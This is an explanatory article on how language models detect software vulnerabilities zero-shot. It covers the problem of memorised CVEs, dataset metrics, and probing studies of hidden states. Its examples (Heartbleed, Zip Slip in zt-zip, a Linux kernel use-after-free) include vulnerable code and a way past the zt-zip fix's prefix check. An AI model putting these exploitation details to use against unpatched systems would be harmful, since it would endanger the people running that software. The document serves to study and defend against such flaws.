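# Zero-shot vulnerability detection by language models and the problem of memorised defects

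## Vulnerabilities, training data and the zero-shot question

A vulnerability is a defect in software that an attacker can use to break its security, for example to read private data or take a service offline. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can look for such defects. A user pastes in code and asks whether it is vulnerable. Researchers call this zero-shot vulnerability detection if the request contains no worked examples and nobody has trained the model further for the task.

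Language models can detect vulnerabilities zero-shot, sometimes very well. As of late 2026, the strongest models find flaws in widely used software that no human had reported. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them of high severity. It remains unclear how often models judge unfamiliar code correctly, and whether a good test score is evidence of that, because models learn from the public record of past vulnerabilities and researchers draw most of their tests from the same record.

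### How a flaw becomes public text

Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL let a client send a server a "heartbeat" message containing some data and a number giving its length, and the server sent the data back. The faulty code used the number without checking it against the size of the message that had arrived. A client could therefore send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include private keys.

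Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw. Henson (2014) fixed it on 5 April 2014 in the commit (a recorded change to the code) *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*. The fix added a few lines that compare the claimed length with the real one and drop the message if the claimed length does not fit within the real one. In the commit's note, Henson described the flaw in plain English and gave its identifier, CVE-2014-0160. Two days later OpenSSL (2014) published a security advisory that repeated his description almost word for word, listed the affected versions and told users to upgrade to version 1.0.1g.

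A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability in one product. Whoever finds a flaw requests a number from an organisation authorised by the CVE Program to assign them, often the software's maker. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) then require that organisation to publish a record that names at least one affected product, gives the type or cause of the flaw, summarises it in prose and links to at least one other public page about it. A bug that has no effect on security should not get a number.

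The organisation that assigns a CVE to an individual flaw should give the flaw's type as a CWE, an entry in a public catalogue of weakness types. Each type is a kind of mistake that programmers make repeatedly. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Heartbleed under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. Another common type is CWE-416, use after free. *Use After Free*, from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the CVE Program, defines this weakness as continuing to use memory after releasing it, when the memory may already belong to another part of the program.

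The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a new CVE usually appears there within an hour, and staff then use public material to add a CWE type and a severity score to the records within their remit. After CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add detail only to records that met its priority criteria, so many recent CVEs contain little beyond what the assigning organisation wrote. The records of old and famous vulnerabilities contain far more detail, as with Heartbleed, where NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* names the two faulty source files and links to dozens of other pages, including the fix and working attack code.

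### How that text gets into training data

All of this is deliberately public, because users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they have not heard of. Anyone collecting text to train a model can therefore obtain it too. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an open collection that includes source code from the Software Heritage archive, documentation, and discussion from the code-hosting site GitHub, in both issues (where people report bugs) and pull requests (where they propose changes). The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats that collection as the industry standard for training code models.

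Some developers also train their models on the fixes. For *StarCoder* (2023), an earlier model from the same project, the developers formatted each commit as the original code, followed by the commit message and the changed code. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a larger set of 74 million commits from 140,000 GitHub repositories, or about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The model had to use the commit message and parts of the repository from before the change to predict which files the commit changed and how.

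In StarCoder's format, the Heartbleed fix would be a single document containing the faulty function, an English diagnosis with a CVE number, and the corrected function. That is close to a solved exercise in vulnerability detection, though nobody wrote it as one. *Seed-Coder* also kept only repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks and 100 commits, which favours well-known projects, the source of many published CVEs. The companies behind the strongest commercial models disclose much less about their data, but it would be surprising if they had left out public security records.

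### Prompting and fine-tuning

Shahriar and colleagues used about as plain a zero-shot prompt as one could write:

> Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable.

The code came next, with instructions for formatting the answer, which had to include a location and an explanation of at most ten words. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question. Neither zero-shot nor few-shot prompting changes the model. In fine-tuning, developers change an existing model by training it further, here on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe", until it becomes a specialised detector.

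Most of the older literature is about fine-tuning. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection and Repair*, reviewed 58 studies up to March 2024 and found that 73% of the work on detection used fine-tuning, 17% used prompting, and 10% looked up related material and added it to the prompt. The most common model was CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The claim that "language models can detect vulnerabilities" may therefore mean very different things in two papers. Basic and Giaretta (2026), in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, avoid this confusion by reserving "large language model" for big systems that answer prompts and treating small fine-tuned models such as CodeBERT as a separate, older family.

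Authors do not always use "zero-shot" strictly either. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) say in their introduction that they tried zero-shot prompting on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the set-up they describe later has one condition with two worked examples and another that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The set-up is therefore worth checking before comparing two "zero-shot" results.

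### Four tasks that share the name "detection"

In the usual task, as Zhou and colleagues formulate it, the model reads a single function and labels it "vulnerable" or "safe". A model could correctly label the old heartbeat function behind Heartbleed "vulnerable" while blaming a harmless line, and the test would still mark it correct. A single function may also not contain enough information to decide. When Ding and colleagues checked functions from existing datasets by hand, they found some where the flaw lay in the interaction of several functions.

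A stricter task is to locate the fault. For Heartbleed, this means finding the heartbeat function and the place in it where the code uses the claimed length without checking it. A model may also have to name the weakness type, which here is CWE-125. It can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

Searching a whole repository is much closer to what a security team wants than testing selected functions. The model receives an entire codebase, such as OpenSSL or Firefox, and has to work out where to look. It usually does this with the help of a scaffold, a surrounding program that selects code, calls the model many times and filters its reports. A repository search also covers far more safe code than a test on selected functions, so the same false-positive rate produces more false alarms for each real vulnerability found.

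### PrimeVul, and why rare flaws spoil good scores

Many of the published results come from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding and colleagues released in 2024. Earlier datasets took commits that fixed a vulnerability and labelled the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. But developers often tidy up other code in the same commit, so some of these labels were wrong. Ding and colleagues sampled 50 functions labelled vulnerable in CodeXGLUE, a popular dataset, and judged only 24% of the labels correct.

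PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security commit changed, or if the National Vulnerability Database entry pointed to it. In a manual check, labels from the first rule were right 86% of the time and labels from the second 92%. The fixed versions of these functions, and functions that the commits left unchanged, are labelled safe. The dataset also contains 5,480 pairs of the same function before and after its fix, with at least 80% of the text unchanged.

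Papers report different totals for the dataset, apparently because it exists in several versions. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) gives 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions for version 0.1, the same counts as in the original paper. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) reports 224,533 functions, of which 6,062 (about 2.7%) are vulnerable.

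That small share matters a lot for the four standard measures:

- Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the detector reports.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that it wrongly reports.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are real vulnerabilities.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either of the two is low.

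Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scans 10,000 functions, with the same proportion of vulnerable functions as PrimeVul.

| | Detector reports "vulnerable" | Detector reports "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 216 | 54 | 270 |
| Safe functions | 973 | 8,757 | 9,730 |

It finds 216 of the 270 flaws and raises 973 false alarms. Precision is 216 ÷ 1,189, or about 18%, so more than four in five reports are wrong. The F1 score is about 30%.

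On a balanced test of 270 vulnerable functions and 270 safe ones, the same detector still finds 216 flaws but raises only 27 false alarms. Its precision rises to 89% and its F1 score to 84%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A score on a balanced test therefore can't be compared directly with a score on PrimeVul's full test set, and neither carries over directly to a whole repository, where flaws are probably rarer still. If only 10 functions in 10,000 were vulnerable, this detector would find 8 of them and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms.

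Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading here. The detector in the table is right 89.7% of the time, while a program that always answers "safe" is right 97.3% of the time and finds no vulnerabilities. The F1 score can also mislead on balanced tests, where always answering "vulnerable" scores 67%. Ding and colleagues propose a measure that avoids both problems. They tune the detector until its false positive rate is at most 0.5%, then calculate the share of vulnerabilities it misses. Keeping recall high at that setting is difficult, but if the example detector could keep its 80% recall, it would raise about 49 false alarms instead of 973, and its precision would be about 82%.

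### Analysis or memory

None of these measures records how the model reached its answer. A model given the old heartbeat function may well reply that the code is vulnerable, that a bounds check is missing and that the type is CWE-125. It may have traced the claimed length through the code and found that nothing limits it, or it may have matched the function to published descriptions of Heartbleed and repeated them. The reply and the score are the same in both cases, but only the first method is useful on code that nobody has written about yet.

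Contamination is the presence of test cases, or of text that gives their answers, in a model's training data. An advisory can contaminate a test even if the code itself was never in the training data. Contamination is also a concern outside security. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports a search for leaked cases from 83 software engineering benchmarks, and the StarCoder training data it covers came from public GitHub repositories from 2015 to 2022. A zero-shot test can still be contaminated, because "zero-shot" means only that the user supplied no examples in the prompt. The training data may still have included the same function and its fix, possibly many times.

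Ding and colleagues removed duplicates from PrimeVul and split the data by date, with the oldest 80% of functions for training and the newest 10% for testing. This keeps the test cases out of the data a researcher uses to fine-tune a detector, but it can't keep them out of the much larger body of text that a general model's developer collected beforehand. The dataset appeared in March 2024, so every fix in it predates that month and almost certainly predates the training cutoff (the date after which no text entered the training data) of any leading model of late 2026.

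Contamination does not prove memorisation, which means answering from a stored case instead of from the code shown. A model may have been trained on an obscure commit once and retained nothing usable. It may also have memorised a case that it could have analysed anyway, so even proof of memorisation would not show that the model lacks the ability to analyse the code.

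## How training on code and defect reports produces a zero-shot verdict

A language model learns about vulnerabilities as a by-product of learning to predict text. CVE-2018-1002201, a flaw in the Java library zt-zip, is a convenient example of how training text leads to a verdict, because the faulty code is short and people have written a lot about the flaw.

### The Zip Slip flaw

zt-zip unpacks zip archives. Each file in an archive has a name, which may include folders, and the library writes the file to that place inside a directory that the application has chosen. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". Common archiving tools don't usually let anyone put such a path into an archive, but an attacker can build one by hand. Simplified, one of zt-zip's unpacking methods, called `process`, did this:

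```java
String name = withoutTopFolder(entry.getName());
File file = new File(outputDir, name);
copy(in, file);
```

Suppose an application unpacks uploads into `/srv/app/uploads`, and an archive contains a file called `pkg/../../evil.sh`. The method drops the top folder, `pkg`, and joins the rest to the output directory, which gives `/srv/evil.sh`, a path outside the uploads directory. If an attacker overwrites a program this way, the server may later run the attacker's code. The security company Snyk found this flaw in thousands of projects in 2018. Its disclosure, *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, classes the flaw as a form of directory traversal, also called path traversal.

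Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, print the method with its fix. The fix adds a check before anything reaches the disk, again simplified here:

```java
if (name.contains("..") && !file.getCanonicalPath()
        .startsWith(outputDir.getCanonicalPath()))
    throw new ZipException("...");
```

`getCanonicalPath` resolves the dots in a path and returns the actual location. If the name contains two dots and that location doesn't begin with the output directory's path, the method does not write the file. Dozono and colleagues treat `process` as the only correct location of the flaw. Miggo's *CVE-2018-1002201*, a security vendor's analysis of the same fix, identifies three critical points in the file, so the correct location is a little uncertain.

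### What next-token training rewards

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model reads text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the training process tries to reduce this penalty:

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The official description of the zt-zip flaw begins with the statement that the library is "vulnerable to directory traversal". If the model gives the word "traversal" a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. At 90%, it is about 0.1. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have lowered the batch's total penalty.

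A model can lower the penalty by storing the sentence. This helps here because the same sentence appears in NVD's *CVE-2018-1002201*, the entry in the National Vulnerability Database, and other sites copy it. One copy is in OSV's *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018), a record in a database of open-source software flaws, which also links to the commit with the fix. But a training set contains many documents about path traversal, with different products, variable names and programming languages, and storing each one separately uses a lot of the model's capacity. Learning what they have in common uses less. Roughly, a file name comes from outside, the code joins it to a directory, nothing checks the result, and the nearby text mentions traversal and overwritten files. A model that has learned this pattern can better predict the next such document, even one it has never seen, which is the basic reason to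 expect zero-shot detection to work at all.

Some documents are more useful for this than others. An advisory often names a product, a version and a type of flaw without showing any code, so it mostly helps a model memorise cases. In StarCoder's format for commits, the message comes between the old code and the new code. A model can predict a message about a missing path check more easily if it has detected something wrong in the old code, and it can predict the new code more easily if it can turn the message into an edit. A tutorial may be even more useful than a commit. Snyk's disclosure includes a seven-line example, points to the line that joins the file name to the directory, and explains where `evil.sh` ends up as a result. Dozono and colleagues expect the training data to include blog posts, vulnerability reports and tutorials of this kind as well as code.

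Next-token training does not reward secure code over insecure code, though. According to Snyk, Java had no central library for high-level archive handling, so developers wrote their own unpacking code and shared it on sites such as Stack Overflow. Some of this code was faulty, and most people who copied it presumably didn't know. A model trained on this text is rewarded as much for reproducing the faulty code as for reproducing the warning about it, and it may well learn to do both.

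### From a question to a verdict

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text. Given the old `process` method and the question "Is this code vulnerable?", it might answer, or it might just as easily write a second question, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction training. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

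Instruction training needn't mention Zip Slip. It has to teach the model to answer questions about the code it is given, but the model can learn to connect that code with the flaw during pre-training. Reinforcement learning on programming problems may also help, since it rewards models for working through code correctly and not just for describing it.

When the moment comes to answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt allows only the answers "vulnerable" and "safe", the verdict depends on the difference between two of these:

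s = log P("vulnerable" | prompt, code) − log P("safe" | prompt, code)

If the program running the model always picks the likelier word, the answer is "vulnerable" when s is above zero and "safe" when it is below. If s is −0.4 for the old `process` method and −1.1 for the fixed one, both verdicts are "safe", although the old version scores as riskier. A different prompt, such as one that tells the model to act as a suspicious auditor, might raise s by 1 for any code. The scores would then be 0.6 and −0.1, and both verdicts would be right. If s rose by another 1, both verdicts would be "vulnerable". What the model has learned about the flaw is the same in all three cases, but it can be hidden by response bias, the model's tendency to give one answer whatever the code.

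Real prompts often don't ask for a one-word verdict. Dozono and colleagues told their models to act as security experts and return a list of vulnerable methods in a fixed format. An empty list means "safe", so the model makes its decision right after the opening bracket, when it either closes the list or starts an entry. The prompt also asked for no false positives, which favours closing the list, and no missed vulnerabilities, which favours starting an entry.

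Many recent models also write out some reasoning first. The verdict then depends on the prompt, the code and the reasoning r that the model happened to produce:

P(verdict | prompt, code) = Σ_r P(r | prompt, code) × P(verdict | prompt, code, r)

The sum runs over everything the model might have written, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. Reasoning also lets the model trace `name` from the archive to the disk in several small steps, writing down each result and using it in the next, instead of making the whole inference at once. It can also make a mistake in an early step and base later steps on it.

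### Memory, pattern matching and tracing

A model can give the right answer about the old `process` method in at least three ways. It may have memorised the case, so that it recalls "Zip Slip" and the rest of the advisory when given the method's text. It may match the code to a general pattern, in which a program joins an archive entry's name to a directory and writes the file. Or it may trace the file name from the archive, through the top-folder step and the path, to the copy, find that nothing along the way stops the two dots, and conclude that an attacker can write outside the directory.

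These predict different results once the code changes:

| | Same flaw in a new project | Same method with new names | Patched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the case | No direct help | Often fails, unless other distinctive text survives | "Vulnerable" if the model ignores the edit, "safe" if it has also memorised the fix |
| General pattern | Works if the code looks like the usual examples | Works if the pattern doesn't depend on the names | Depends on whether the pattern includes the check |
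| Tracing | Works if the relevant code is in the prompt | Works | Works, and may show that a fix is incomplete |

None of these predictions is certain. Renaming `process` and its variables would leave zt-zip's unusual error message about "multiple roots", which could be enough to identify the library. A model can also combine the methods. A human reviewer who has read about Zip Slip knows to look at how a program builds its paths, then checks whether this program does it safely, and a model may do much the same. Prior knowledge helps the model here, and using it is as legitimate as it would be for the human reviewer.

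Pattern matching has a known source of false alarms in this case. Snyk also keeps a public list of affected projects, under the same title as its disclosure. The list ends with projects, including the build tool Gradle and the development environment IntelliJ, that contain the faulty pattern but that an attacker probably can't exploit. A detector that looks only for the pattern would report all of these as vulnerabilities. To avoid that, it would have to establish where the archives come from and who controls them, and the function may not contain this information.

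The fix for zt-zip is also an interesting test because the check, as Dozono and colleagues print it, has a gap. It compares the two paths as plain text. An entry called `pkg/../uploads-old/evil.sh` leads to `/srv/app/uploads-old/evil.sh`, which is outside the output directory but begins with `/srv/app/uploads`, so the check lets it through. This is still a path traversal, though much narrower than the original flaw, since the attacker can reach only neighbouring paths whose names start the same way. Aikido (2026), a security company, reported the same mistake in versions 3.0.0 to 3.3.1 of rubyzip, a Ruby library for zip files. A model that has memorised the zt-zip fix should call the patched method safe, and so should a model that matches the pattern "path built, then checked". Only tracing a well-chosen file name through the check would expose the problem, and a model that did this would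 be scored as wrong because the usual answer key labels the patched method safe.

zt-zip has since supplied another example. vuln.today's *Zt Zip*, a page that collects the library's CVEs, lists CVE-2026-63436, published on 3 November 2026. A separate unpacking interface, `Zips`, had no protection against names such as `../escape/poc.txt` in versions up to 1.17, although the older `ZipUtil.unpack` already had its check. Before November, a model going by memory would have had a public record that zt-zip fixed its traversal problem in version 1.13, and might have called the `Zips` code safe. It might also have connected zt-zip with Zip Slip so strongly that it called any code from the library vulnerable, and been right by luck. Tests with patched and rewritten code try to separate these possibilities.

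### Reading the hidden states

Another approach is to look inside the model. As a model processes code, each of its layers turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a hidden state h and calculates

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers collect hidden states for code that they know to be vulnerable or safe, and fit w and b so that vulnerable code gets a high score. They leave the model itself unchanged. Then they try the probe on code that they held back.

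A linear probe is deliberately simple. It can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state, so if it detects vulnerabilities, the information was already there in an accessible form. A large classifier could learn to detect vulnerabilities by itself, or memorise its training examples, so its success would reveal little about the model.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal et al., July 2025) compared linear probes with prompting on Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models that newer ones have since overtaken. The test code covered nine weakness types, and half of it was vulnerable. When asked for a yes or no, the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were right 51%, 49% and 40% of the time. Probes on the same models were right 69%, 79% and 82% of the time.

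Each of those prompts contained two vulnerable examples, two safe ones and a description of the weakness, so they weren't zero-shot. The 40% is also low partly because around 27% of that model's answers were unusable and counted as wrong. Without them, it would be roughly 55%. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is more informative. It correctly flagged 23% of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged about 24% of the safe ones, so its answers contained almost no information about the flaw, even though the probe found quite a lot in its hidden states.

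The probes had an advantage because Yu and colleagues trained a separate one for each weakness type on about 50 to 150 labelled samples, whereas the prompted model was given only four. A probe could learn from those labels both what to look for and where to draw the line between vulnerable and safe code. When the researchers gave the models only the code, without the worked examples, the probes fell to 66%, 68% and 75%, still far better than the models' own answers.

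*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, October 2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind in three newer open models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. It used PrimeVul and a more elaborate probe that could give more weight to particular tokens. The probe classified 59% to 60% of the test functions correctly, while direct yes-or-no answers from the same models were 7.4 to 8.7 points worse, close to chance. In a validation test, averaging over all tokens instead lowered the score by 4.2 points, which suggests that the evidence is concentrated in a few places in the code, as one would expect of a flaw like Zip Slip, where most of the method is harmless.

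Reasoning can recover some of the difference. VulTriage, a scaffold that adds background knowledge and calls the model three times, reached 59.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash, about the same as the probe, but only about 54% with the other two models. So a model that gives a poor one-word verdict may still have learned something about the flaw. None of these scores is impressive, though, and none comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

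### Single functions and pairs

A probe can give the right answer without detecting the vulnerability itself, for example if vulnerable functions in the dataset are longer or come from projects with a certain coding style. Comparing a function with its own patched version removes many of these differences. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, October 2026) makes this comparison with eight open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. Its main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C code from before and after a security fix.

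They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes were good at telling weakness types apart among vulnerable samples, with a median AUROC of 0.877. They could do this without detecting the flaws themselves, because code that builds database queries looks different from code that copies memory whether or not either has a flaw. For closely related memory errors, the figure fell to between 0.58 and 0.72. The best probe reached only 0.648 when judging whether a single function was vulnerable.

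They then subtracted the average hidden state of the fixed versions from that of the vulnerable versions to get a direction, d. In 87% to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version v lay further along this direction than its fixed version f, meaning that (v − f) · d was above zero. Guessing would give 50%.

The two results fit together. Imagine two functions whose positions along d are as follows:

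| | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Function B | 2.1 | 1.9 |

In both pairs, the vulnerable version scores higher than the fixed one. But no single cut-off can separate the vulnerable versions from the fixed ones, because the fixed version of A scores far above the vulnerable version of B. Scores differ much more between unrelated functions than between the two versions of one function. Someone reviewing a proposed edit has both versions and could compare their scores, but someone searching a repository for unknown flaws has only one version of each function.

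Melo and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models can find unknown vulnerabilities in real software yet do badly as classifiers. The idea is reasonable, but the models they probed are small and aren't the ones making those discoveries. They also examined only a fixed snapshot of each model's state, with no reasoning and no surrounding code.

The 87% figure has another possible explanation, which the researchers raise. In every pair, one version comes before an edit and the other after it, so the direction might partly capture what edited code tends to look like, such as having more checks, instead of what makes code vulnerable. A good control would use pairs from edits unrelated to security, but the one comparable dataset they found, for C++, has only 16 examples. They tested for length, since the vulnerable versions in their data are 20% longer on average. With the effect of length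 removed, the single-function probes still peaked between 0.64 and 0.66. A direction learned from one family of flaws also ordered about 84% of pairs from other families correctly, with weaker results for injection flaws. The direction therefore isn't specific to one kind of bug, but a direction that only captured whether code came before or after an edit would transfer in the same way.

The scores of two models without instruction training support the account of pre-training given above. StarCoder2-7B and StarCoder2-15B are plain next-token predictors, and their best single-function scores after the correction for length, 0.644 and 0.641, are almost the same as those of the six instruction-trained models, 0.643 to 0.657. The weak signal therefore seems to be present before instruction training. A comparison of the same model before and after instruction training would be more convincing.

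None of this rules out memorisation. Melo and colleagues took their main dataset from fixes listed in OSV and the National Vulnerability Database, and models may have seen many of these commits in training. A hidden state that identifies a function from a known advisory could help a probe as much as one that represents a missing check. Lbath and Amini found that keeping whole projects out of the probe's training data lowered performance by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, but the model may still have seen those projects in pre-training. They plan to test on flaws disclosed after each model's training cutoff, which would be much better evidence.

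### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show how the model reaches its verdict. The weights w belong to a classifier that the researchers built, and the model never calculates that classifier's score. The model's hidden states contain much information that doesn't affect a given answer. A probe could probably tell whether a programmer indents with tabs or spaces, but that wouldn't mean the model's security verdicts depend on indentation. Results from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest that information about a flaw can also go unused, since a probe could detect the flaw from the hidden states while the model's answers were no better than chance.

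To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene. They can shift the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model is running and see whether the verdict changes, then shift it equally far in random directions to check that not just any disturbance has this effect. Yu and colleagues ran a related experiment on models writing code instead of judging it. Whenever a probe detected a risk, they added directions derived from their data to the hidden states. An automatic code checker then judged the resulting programs.

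Pushing the 7-billion-parameter model towards security along the direction taken from the linear probes raised its share of secure programs from 76.8% to 84.3%. Pushing the other way, which should have made the code less secure, also raised the share, to 80.4%, so the first increase isn't clear evidence that the model uses the signal. In the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models, the push towards security made almost no difference. Directions based on the difference between average hidden states, the method that Melo and colleagues also used, moved security up or down as intended in all three models, though by less than one percentage point each way in the largest. The two pushes weren't exact opposites, because the researchers applied the harmful one all the time and for every weakness type at once. These results are modest evidence that such directions affect the code a model writes, but they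 don't show whether the directions affect its verdicts.

The three probing studies also don't trace any verdict to particular training documents. In principle, a developer could remove everything about Zip Slip from the training data, retrain the model, and ask it about the old `process` method. If it still found the flaw, memory of the case could not be the explanation. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so in practice researchers would have to estimate a document's influence or search for signs of memorised text. StarCoder2 suits such work because its training data is open, so anyone can check whether it includes the method, its fix and the advisory. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models.

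## What zero-shot detection depends on

A model may find a flaw in one test and miss the same flaw in another because it was given less of the code or a different prompt, or because it reasoned differently on that run. Some weakness types and programming languages also seem harder than others. Most published tests of these effects used models that newer ones now outperform, so comparisons within a test are more informative than its absolute scores.

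### The code in view

CVE-2024-41010 is a use after free in the Linux kernel. Linux attaches objects called qdiscs to a network device to control how it handles packets. Two kinds of qdisc, ingress and clsact, use a record called `tcx_entry`. When the kernel destroys an ingress qdisc, it has to decide whether to free that record too. Simplified, the faulty version of the function `ingress_destroy` did this:

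```c
tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, false);
if (!tcx_entry_is_active(entry))
    tcx_entry_free(entry);
```

This looks careful. The function marks the record as inactive, checks whether anything still needs it, and only then frees it. The problem lies in how the kernel stores "active", and the definition of that field is in a different file, `include/net/tcx.h`:

```c
struct tcx_entry {
    ...
    bool miniq_active;
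    ...
};
```

A boolean can record that a qdisc is using the entry, but not how many are. This matters when someone replaces an ingress qdisc that has a shared block of packet filters with a clsact one, because the kernel sets up the new qdisc before it destroys the old one. The fix, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-41010 Detail*, turns the boolean into a counter:

| Event | Boolean (faulty) | Counter (fixed) |
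|---|---|---|
| Kernel creates the ingress qdisc | false → true | 0 → 1 |
| Kernel creates the clsact qdisc | stays true | 1 → 2 |
| Kernel destroys the ingress qdisc | true → false, and the kernel frees the entry | 2 → 1 |
| Kernel destroys the clsact qdisc | Kernel uses the freed entry | 1 → 0, and the kernel frees the entry |

Nobody could confirm this flaw from `ingress_destroy` alone. The word `false` hints at a boolean, but even with the type definition, a reader would need to know that two qdiscs can share an entry and in what order the kernel creates and destroys them. If a model sees only the function, "safe" is a reasonable answer, but a test would mark it wrong. A model that answers "vulnerable" has either guessed or used information from outside the prompt, possibly the CVE record, which has been public since July 2024. When a test leaves out the necessary code, a model can therefore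 score better by remembering the flaw than by analysing the function.

PrimeVul has cases like this too, even though it favours fixes that changed a single function. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In the database MariaDB, the body of one vulnerable function is just `return true;`, and the flaw lies in how another part of the program uses that return value. In a Linux USB driver, the vulnerable function releases a lock, and nothing in it shows that its callers sometimes pass it a null pointer.

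Missing code can also make safe code look faulty. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, gave GPT-4o a patched function that calls `erealloc` to get more memory. `erealloc` stops the program if it fails, but its code wasn't in the prompt. The model assumed that it might return a null pointer instead, as the standard function `realloc` can, and reported a vulnerability. The researchers then built a set of 2,000 patched pairs that included surrounding functions and types, and tested 13 models on it. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, at 67%. Earlier tests on isolated functions had often produced results near chance, but they used different cases, so the extra code may not explain the whole improvement.

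One solution is to let the model request the code it needs. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, comparing their requests with a list of the outside code that each verdict required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet requested 41% of the necessary type definitions and 37% of the necessary functions, while GPT-4.1 requested 20% and 28%. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1 also compiled the list, which a manual check found correct in only 83% of cases. Still, models that request so few type definitions would probably often miss one like `tcx_entry`.

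Including all the related code has problems too. Many older detectors can read only 512 tokens, which is too few for many functions, let alone the code around them. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave UniXcoder, a small fine-tuned model, up to 1,024 tokens. Its accuracy on PrimeVul fell from 56.7% to 54.2% when they added raw code from related functions and variables.

Larger models can read whole files, but length still affects how well they detect flaws. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the vulnerable functions that models detected had a median length of 14 to 33 lines, depending on the model, while those they missed had a median of 64 to 71 lines. This may be because long functions contain harder flaws. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, controlled for this by placing the same flaws at 500-character intervals in files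 of different sizes and filling the remaining space with other code from the same repository. They used five flaws of each of three types. Models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral and Llama 3 families were significantly more likely to miss a flaw near the end of a large file. Cutting files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than 37% on average, though it could also separate a function from the definition that shows why it is vulnerable.

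### The weakness type

Some flaws are recognisable from a few lines, such as Zip Slip, where the line that builds the path is usually close to where the check should be. Others depend on what the program is for. A function that returns a patient's medical record may be correct or a serious vulnerability, depending on who can call it. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a scaffold for two such types, improper access control (CWE-284) and exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). A model first reads the repository and writes a description of the project's purpose, its users and the resources it handles, before examining any function.

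A missing step can also be difficult to notice. A program that connects to a server over an encrypted link should check that the server's certificate belongs to the right host. If the program skips this check, the connection still works and each line of the code may look fine, but an attacker with any valid certificate can impersonate the server. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *VulInstruct* that models often miss such flaws because developers rarely write these expectations down in their code.

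There is little good evidence that models do best on common weakness types, even though they have seen more examples of them. In a test on 794 real vulnerable files, Sovrano and colleagues found that models did worse on common types than on rarer ones. A model got credit only if it named a line that the fix had changed.

| Weakness type | Entries in the National Vulnerability Database, 2022 | GPT-4 Turbo recall | GPT-4o recall |
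|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 1,010 | 60% | 57% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,263 | 47% | 51% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 4,740 | 24% | 31% |

Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in another user's browser, was by far the most common of the three types, but both models found it least often. The prompt named the type to look for and included a worked example of cross-site scripting, which should have made it easier to find. However, three types are too few to establish a general rule, and none of them is really rare.

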